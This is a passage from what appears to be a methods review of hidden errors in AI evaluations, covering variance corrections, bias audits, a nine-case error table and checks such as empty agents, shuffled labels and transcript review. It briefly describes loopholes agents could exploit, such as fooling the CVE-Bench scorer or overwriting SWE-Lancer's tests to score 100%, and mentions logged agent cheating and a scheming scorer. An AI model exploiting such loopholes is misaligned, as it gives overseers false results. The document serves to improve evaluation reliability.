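The second factor, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than a program would calculate if it treated the answers as independent. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 1,000 answers carry as much information as 182 independent ones. The program's standard error is too small by a factor of √5.5, or 2.35. A result reported as z = 3, with a p-value of 0.003, should be z = 1.3, with a p-value of 0.20.

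In the dosage audit, the four identical answers to each question had a correlation of 1, and so a design effect of 4. If the auditor compares the male and female versions of each item directly, whatever the two versions share cancels out. The design effect then depends on the correlation between the differences, which can be much smaller.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, reports a result that no longer held after this correction. The study tested whether AI code reviewers find more planted defects when they examine the code twice, and did not concern bias. It used eight cases with three runs each. One two-pass set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. Treating the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017.

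But the three runs on a case usually had the same outcome. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, the reviewer found the defect every time or never. Kwon therefore repeated the test with the case as the unit, and the p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.0625. The two-pass set-up had done better in five cases and worse in none. If neither set-up were better, the chance of all five cases favoring the same one would be 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. The p-value for a comparison with an outside tool rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Correcting for the study's four comparisons would have made both results non-significant even without grouping the runs by case, since 4 × 0.017 = 0.068.

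### A different judge or a different prompt

The auditor's choice of judge and prompt might also affect the result. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only the rating scale, such as its range or whether it includes negative numbers, moved about 20% of texts into a different category.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes adding all such sources together as "total evaluation error". In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

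(variance between items)/N + (variance between prompts)/V + (variance between judges)/M,

for N items, V prompts and M judges, plus terms for how these interact. A standard error based only on items leaves out the last two parts, and they don't shrink when the auditor adds items.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across items and 3 points across judges, and the auditor uses one judge. The usual standard error counts only the variation between items, while the full one also counts the variation between judges. With 100 items, the usual standard error is 4 points and the full one is 5. With 10,000 items, the usual one falls to 0.4 points, but the full one is still about 3. In Messing's data from Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all judges and prompts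 only 78% of the time.

On a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Including judges' disagreements about particular items and their different reactions to particular prompts raised this to 73%. Across the safety data and a test of political ratings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the error on the safety benchmark by about half, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

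On another benchmark, *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for an even larger share of the variance in scores, over 94%. Those figures describe average scores and overstate the problem for a bias audit. An audit compares the male and female versions of a prompt, so a judge's general strictness cancels out unless scores reach the end of the scale. Any tendency of a judge to treat the two versions differently does not cancel out.

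Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove a bias they share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher averages the scores of six models from six companies to compare the writing in two groups of discussion posts. The averaged scores correlate well with human ratings (0.76) and show a difference between the groups. In the real data behind the example, there is no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges' errors differed between the groups, which a single overall correlation can't reveal.

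A coding fault can also look like sensitivity to prompts. One of Messing's five prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before the answer. Messing excluded that prompt and found that prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. The share would have been 70% if the pipeline had marked the cut-off replies as wrong.

### When the correction hides a real bias

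All these corrections make it harder to report any bias, including a real one. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 patient descriptions. If rewording flips 10% of answers, and flips from rewording and gender swaps are independent, the difference between the two flip rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A gender swap would then need to flip about 11 points more than rewording to pass the significance threshold corrected for 12 tests. Detecting a true excess of 3 points with 80% probability would take roughly 2,700 descriptions.

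Yang and colleagues say that their small medical datasets limit what the tests can detect, and that some rewordings may change the meaning and so make the baseline too high. They advise readers to treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect from rewording, not necessarily as the absence of an effect. Elsewhere they are less careful, calling the gender results "strong evidence" that earlier findings reflected general sensitivity to prompts. Their method did detect a huge effect when they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, but this shows little about whether it can detect small effects.

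Kwon likewise describes the lost result as "not observable with this design" and recommends using 12 to 25 cases rather than adding runs. If the two set-ups differ on all eight cases, one of them has to win all eight for a simple count of wins to reach significance. A set-up that truly wins 90% of cases would win all eight only 43% of the time, and more runs on the same cases would not change this.

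Whether the wider intervals from total evaluation error are appropriate depends on what the auditor wants to know. Messing reports that they contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time when the auditor cares only about the particular judges used, because they also allow for other judges the auditor might have picked. That allowance does not belong in an audit of how one deployed model with one fixed prompt treats men and women.

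The upper limit of a rating scale can hide effects as well as create them. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes, used a Tobit model, which treats an answer at the top of the scale as "at least this high". In one of its two studies, the scenarios pushed more people to the maximum on every question, and allowing for this made the estimated effects larger.

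An auditor who finds no significant bias can still report how large a bias the data rule out. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) does this for a published claim that the direction of demographic bias in models' decisions depends on the answer format. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When models answered with ratings, one group still had an advantage of 0.047 points, about half the published 0.090, and the data ruled out anything above 0.084. The paper describes this advantage as below its threshold, not as zero, and acknowledges that a reader could see a small, consistent bias in the same numbers.

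Such a limit applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated an audit three times over 13 months. The audited models chose startups to invest in, and the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. New models had the same bias as the retired ones they replaced, but its size and form had changed significantly. One model's pattern of bias had also changed significantly after a year, although the provider still offered it under the same name.

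## What the cases share, and the checks that catch such errors

The bias audits complete the nine cases, which the table compares. Where a case involved several studies, the row describes the most prominent one.

| Case | Where the error was | False finding | Visible clue | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming scorer | Scoring | One model schemes when it thinks nobody is watching | A gap of +0.40 where other gaps were near zero | The team read transcripts |
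| Cut-off articles | Inputs to the model and the reward model | Ordinary training makes a model more persuasive but no more correct | The same letter in nearly every answer | Outsiders reran and read the code |
| Probes on paired data | Split between training and test data | A model stores preferences as comparisons | Accuracy far below chance | The author split the data again by pair |
| Membership tests | Choice of texts to compare | Attacks can tell what a model trained on | Scores rose with the gap in dates | Outsiders ran classifiers that ignored the model |
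| Answer keys | Ground truth | Strong models fail problems they can solve | Models agreed on an answer that the key rejected | Maintainers reviewed the problems again |
| Greenhouse settings | Inputs to the baseline | A cheap language model nearly equals a specialised optimiser | None in the scores | The authors found it but don't say how |
| Cancer predictors | Labels | A model picks the drug that will work | Patient counts swapped relative to their source | Outsiders rebuilt the analysis |
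| Time horizons | Statistical fit | New models' horizons are up to a fifth longer than they should be | None in the results | METR corrected it but doesn't say how it noticed |
| Bias audits | Comparison | A patient's gender changes the model's answers | None until someone tried a neutral rewording | Outsiders added a baseline |

In most of these cases, the headline score did not reveal the error. The evidence was in data the analysts had no particular reason to check, such as how often a model chose each answer letter.

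The membership tests and the bias audits ran as intended but compared the wrong things. Wen and colleagues defend part of the missing text in their study as a design choice. In the other six cases, the code or data contained something the authors would have fixed if they had noticed it, except for the records that investigators say Potti altered deliberately. A test case with a known answer exposes a coding mistake because the output differs from what the author expects. It misses a conceptual mistake because the author expects the wrong output too. Finding such a mistake usually takes a new baseline, or a critic who would have asked the question differently.

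The corrections also differed in how much they changed the results. METR's correction barely changed the trend in time horizons, and the FrontierMath repairs raised every score but kept the ranking similar. Repairing the scheming scorer eliminated the finding. Growth over several years can survive a large correction, but even a small one can erase a difference in scores between two conditions.

The original teams or maintainers found five of the errors and outsiders found four. The teams had their own transcripts and code. Outsiders depended on what the teams had released. Chandna and colleagues could read a public repository, but Baggerly and Coombes had to work out which cell lines an unlabelled file contained.

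### Inputs with known answers

The simplest check is to run inputs whose correct result the auditor already knows. To test a scorer that detects scheming, the auditor could write a few transcripts by hand, some with secret sabotage, some with an open objection and some with ordinary work. The auditor would then record the label each should get and run them through the same code that live runs use. Comparing the live and offline code paths and confirming that deceptive transcripts score above honest ones are versions of this check.

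The check finds reversed labels, misread formats and crude scoring rules, but it misses errors that appear only in cases the auditor did not think to include. For example, the faulty scheming scorer would have passed an innocent transcript in which the model fills in the ranking file on its first turn, so testing the scorer on that transcript would not have exposed the fault.

Inputs that should narrowly fail are especially useful for testing a scorer. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause by getting it to run the SLEEP command. The scorer only checked whether the database's log contained that word, so an agent could pass by writing it in a part of a query that never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Testing the scorer with a query that contained the word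 but never executed it would have exposed the fault, while a genuine attack would have passed as it should.

For tasks that agents perform, Zhu and colleagues also recommend a solver, a program that completes each task by the intended route. If the solver fails, the task or its scorer is broken. They found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate computers, no longer worked because the websites had changed since its release. This lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Rerunning a solver before each evaluation would reveal tasks that have stopped working, but it would miss loopholes because the solver follows only the intended route.

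A check that finds no effect needs to be tested on a case where the effect is known to exist. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested whether their safety probes used the user's request or only the photograph. They removed the request, retrained the probe and looked for a fall in its score. The score did not fall meaningfully on any benchmark, model or layer, and at first they suspected that the probes ignored requests. They then found that the photograph alone determined the label in both benchmarks, so no probe could have passed the check. They repeated the check on their 198 photographs that each had one harmless and one harmful request. It found an effect there, as a working check had to.

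### Planted effects

Planting an effect of known size tests whether the pipeline measures that size correctly. In the dosage audit, the auditor could copy the stored replies, change 20 of the right answers to wrong ones, and score the edited copies. The score should fall by 20 points. With the judge described earlier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would fall by only 12 points on average. The auditor can therefore measure how much the judge shrinks differences between models.

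This test misses constant errors. A scorer that deducts 5 points from every model would still report the full 20-point drop, so the auditor also needs at least one known total. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are clumsier than a model's own mistakes, the judge will look better than it is.

Researchers can plant a fault instead of an effect, to learn how much of a result such a fault could explain. For *Chasing Shadows*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues added 20% of the test data to a model's training data. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion. In that set-up, a 20% leak could explain an F1 advantage of 0.1 but not one of 0.3.

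### An agent that does nothing

In one check, the auditor replaces the model with a program that returns an empty reply, runs every task and investigates each pass. This costs nothing in model fees. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the empty agent scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues report that the same fault affected only 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks, too few for anyone to have noticed from the totals. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, a language model judging some tasks accepted an empty reply as correct when the right answer was "N/A".

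A pass does not always mean the task is bad, because refusing a forbidden request is a real skill. The auditor can keep tasks that test refusal and report them separately, or require the agent to look up the relevant rule before it refuses.

Other dummy agents can reveal different faults. One that copies out the whole database would pass a further 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, because the scorer only checks whether the right text appears somewhere. A passive agent would not have revealed the fault in SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%. An idle agent also can't reveal faults that lower scores, because it fails both broken and sound tasks.

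### Shuffled labels

If the labels have no connection with the inputs, a sound pipeline should find nothing. The auditor can create that situation:

1. Shuffle the labels at random.
2. Rerun the whole pipeline, including the split and the choice of layer and settings.
3. Repeat this m times, and count the b runs that score at least as high as the real one.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

This is the calculation the publisher used for its random number, with the real labelling counted as one of the possible arrangements.

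Step 2 matters most. In the earlier example of a model with 40 useless layers, the best layer reaches an AUROC of about 0.61 by luck. If the auditor repeats the choice of layer after each shuffle, the shuffled runs also average about 0.61, so the real result looks no better than chance. If the auditor instead chooses the layer once and shuffles only the labels for the final score, the shuffled runs average 0.5, and the same 0.61 gets a p-value of about 0.015.

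Shuffling labels can also reveal leakage, depending on how the auditor shuffles them. Suppose the data contain reworded copies that share a label. Shuffling row by row gives the copies different labels, so the leak disappears from the shuffled runs and the real score looks impressive by comparison. If the auditor shuffles labels between whole groups of copies, the copies in each group still share a label, and the leak makes the shuffled runs score well above chance. For pairs with opposite labels, the auditor can toss a coin to decide whether to swap each pair's labels. Grouped splits prevent this leakage.

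Shuffling the labels can't detect a shortcut in the data, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including dates and wording. A classifier that relies on dates will therefore beat all the shuffled runs. Detecting the shortcut takes a blind baseline. Yen's probe study shows a similar limit. With 2,000 shuffles, the test gave the lowest p-value it could, 0.0005, yet random directions also did well on some of the same groups. The labels were related to the activations, but so many directions captured this relationship that the probe's success was little evidence of what the probe had learned.

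With m shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1). Yen also trained probes on shuffled labels 100 times per layer, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. After correction for testing 21 layers, no layer's result could have been significant. Significance would have required at least 419 shuffles per layer.

### Reading transcripts

If an artifact affects a share r of the runs, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen transcripts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For an artifact in 30% of runs, ten transcripts give

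1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%.

The chance falls to 40% if the artifact affects 5% of runs, and to 18% if it affects 2%. A reader who finds no artifact in n transcripts can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 3/n of runs, which is 10% for 30 transcripts and 1% for 300.

Ugwuanyi and co-authors write that reading ten transcripts at the start would have caught both of their worst errors. This is believable because neither error was rare.

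An auditor needs a more selective sample to find rarer faults. Suppose a scorer flags 50 of 1,000 runs and half of the flags are wrong. Ten transcripts drawn at random from all the runs have only a 22% chance of including a false flag, but ten drawn from the flagged runs are almost certain to include one. The auditor also needs a sample of unflagged runs, to look for any the scorer should have flagged.

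Language models can help people review transcripts. CAISI used a tool based on a language model to search its logs for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some cases. Human confirmation removes false alarms but can't find cases the tool missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

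Reviewers cannot detect a weakened baseline or a faulty statistical fit by reading transcripts. They can also miss an error in the inputs if the harness saves the intended text rather than the text it sent. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a log of the full articles would have looked normal. The log has to contain the exact text the model received, including every cut and marker.

### Rebuilding the analysis

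Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (natural language processing), recommend that a second researcher at least review every piece of code, or write another version and compare the results. One program they examined was supposed to count factual errors in computer-written texts, but it stored only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted as having one. The totals would have looked reasonable, but a second program that counted the rows of the data file would have given a higher number.

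Zhang and colleagues calculated every key quantity with two separately written programs. The programs produced different test sets, which led the team to a bug. Each comparison in their data consisted of two samples. One list had an entry for every sample and another had an entry for every comparison, but the code matched the lists line by line and stopped without warning at the end of the shorter one. Comparison 10, for example, should have received the split assigned to samples 19 and 20, but it received the split assigned to sample 10, which belonged to comparison 5.

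Comparisons between programs' outputs need to be strict. In the same project, two programs extracted activations for the same samples, and their results differed by as much as 370. An auditor who checked only cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional, would have accepted them because it stayed above 0.99. One program had stored nearly every row under the wrong sample and the wrong layer. Zhang and colleagues ruled out three other explanations before finding this error. After they fixed it, the two programs agreed exactly for one model and differed only by rounding for the other.

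A rebuilt analysis will repeat any error in material it shares with the original, such as a wrong answer key or a poor definition of scheming. Working from the written description instead of the code makes the rebuilt version more independent, but the description is often incomplete. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tried to reconstruct eight cybersecurity benchmarks from their documentation. They looked for nine settings in each, such as the prompt template and the limit on reply length, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings.

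### Keeping old results and raw outputs

Correcting the mismatched lists changed the numbers only modestly, but it overturned the central conclusion Zhang and colleagues had drawn at that stage. They had concluded that a probe that needs little extra compute, because it reads activations the model has already computed, was more sensitive than a probe on a separate safety check. In the corrected results, the probe on the separate check did better in one of the four comparisons.

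They had kept the old tables, so the cause of the reversal was clear. Without those tables, they argue, the revision would have looked like "a change of mind" and hidden the bug. They also published a log of claims they had abandoned. One claim was that the low-compute probe was 543 times faster. That figure compared a time for single requests with a time for batches of eight, and the corrected figure is 409. The log is the project's own record, and they acknowledge that they can't prove to outsiders when they set each decision rule.

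Raw outputs are at least as valuable as old tables, because anyone can rescore them. On one task, Berriche and colleagues found that the benchmark could parse only 2 of 1,000 replies from Google's model Gemma-4. Both were correct, and the benchmark ignored the other 998, so it reported 100%. Counting every reply gives 0.2%, without running the model again. But rescoring can fix only the steps after the model replies. With standardised prompts, reply limits and scoring, Gemma-4 got 70.9%, so neither 100% nor 0.2% was a good measure of its ability.

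### How common the errors are

Evertz and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Not every pitfall makes a finding false. Failing to state the exact version of a model, for example, makes a study hard to repeat but doesn't make it wrong. Cutting inputs short can do more damage. About 49% of the vulnerable functions that Evertz and colleagues examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit in such studies.

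Berriche and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of failure in each of their eight benchmarks. They found 34 instances among the 120 combinations, with at least two in every benchmark. The largest effects on scores exceeded 80 points. In one benchmark, the limit on reply length was below the minimum the hosting service accepted, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the answers. With a higher limit, it scored 81.4%.

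Few analysts would believe a score of 0.3% for such a model, but smaller effects are more likely to go unnoticed. Changing how the program extracts answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some of those moves reflect legitimate choices, and Berriche and colleagues don't present their own settings as universally correct. One such choice is whether to let a model use tools. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scores 74% on a materials science test with tools and 38% without them.

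Among agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found seven with flawed tasks and seven with flawed scoring.

The problem is older than current models. Thomson and colleagues systematically selected and repeated six experiments from 2018 to 2022 in which people had judged computer-written text, and found flaws in all six. Some were minor, such as a wrong number in a paper's text, but two experiments had coding errors. Only 13% of the authors they contacted were willing and able to supply the information needed to repeat their experiments, and the other experiments may well have had more flaws.

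Reviewers find far more errors when they can see more of the underlying data. Thomson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Carlisle of medical trials submitted to one journal, which identified flaws in 44% of the trials with data on individual patients and in 2% of those without. A low count of known errors in AI evaluations could likewise mean that few teams release their transcripts.

None of these reviews estimates how often a silent error makes a published conclusion false. That would require recomputing the results of a random sample of studies from their raw outputs.

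### Review by AI models

An AI model can read an entire repository in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for the second reviewer. In Kwon's small study of AI code reviewers, a single pass found the planted defect 58% of the time. Thomson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of one or two defects per 100 lines in software that has not gone through rigorous quality control. By that rule, a 500-line analysis would contain five to ten defects, and a reviewer that found 58% of them would miss two to four. Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than the ones analysts make themselves.

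Kwon's reviewers usually got the same result each time they examined a case, so running the same reviewer twice would overlook more than the 18% of defects (0.42²) expected if its misses were independent. A different model or a person is more likely to find what the first reviewer overlooked.

In one of the nine cases, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original study's code. The model found the cut-off inputs. It also reported several possible faults in the training algorithm, but the commenter had not checked these. This is weak evidence that the model can find such bugs, because the post was already about the cut-off inputs and the other reports may be false alarms.

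False alarms take time to resolve. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among models to flag suspicious answer keys. An automated checker with web search then examined 998 of the flags, confirming 23.8% as errors and rejecting 65.4%. The study covered answer keys, but a reviewer of code faces the same trade-off between catching errors and spending time on false alarms. A reviewer that also edits the code can introduce new errors, so the auditor should rerun the inputs with known answers after each change.

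### Surprising results, expected results and the cost of checking

Analysts tend to check the results that surprise them. Ugwuanyi and co-authors read the transcripts behind o1's exciting gap, but they nearly accepted Minimax's covert-action rates of 8%, 3%, 0% and 0%, which looked unremarkable. Chandna and colleagues at first saw the study by Wen and colleagues as "a clear demonstration of intuitions" common in AI safety. They noticed the problem only because they wanted to build on the work.

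Checking only surprising results biases the remaining errors toward the expected conclusion, even though it makes sense to check surprises first because they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 studies contain 200 hidden errors, of which 100 push the result toward what the researchers expect and 100 push it away. The researchers check only the surprising results, including all 100 that errors pushed away, and find 80 of those errors. Of the 120 errors left, 100 support the expected conclusion. If they had checked a random half of the studies with the same success rate, they would also have found about 80 errors, but the remaining 120 would have been split about evenly between the two directions.

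An auditor can reduce this bias by choosing the checks before seeing any results and applying them to every model and condition. Thomson and colleagues recommend registering the procedure in advance, running a pilot, and then checking the pilot's results both by hand and automatically.

The checks vary widely in the time and money they require. Testing a pipeline with an empty agent or a few known transcripts takes an afternoon at most. Linear probes are also quick to rerun, and Yen's comparison with random directions took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor. Ding and Feng spent $17.42 on model fees in their original run, but only $1.29 on the correction because they could replay stored conversations.

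Shuffling the labels takes much more compute when each shuffle means repeating a large training run. For Chandna and colleagues' training with full articles, 19 shuffles, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05, would have taken about 456 processor-days. But printing one prompt exactly as the model received it would have shown that the article was cut off.
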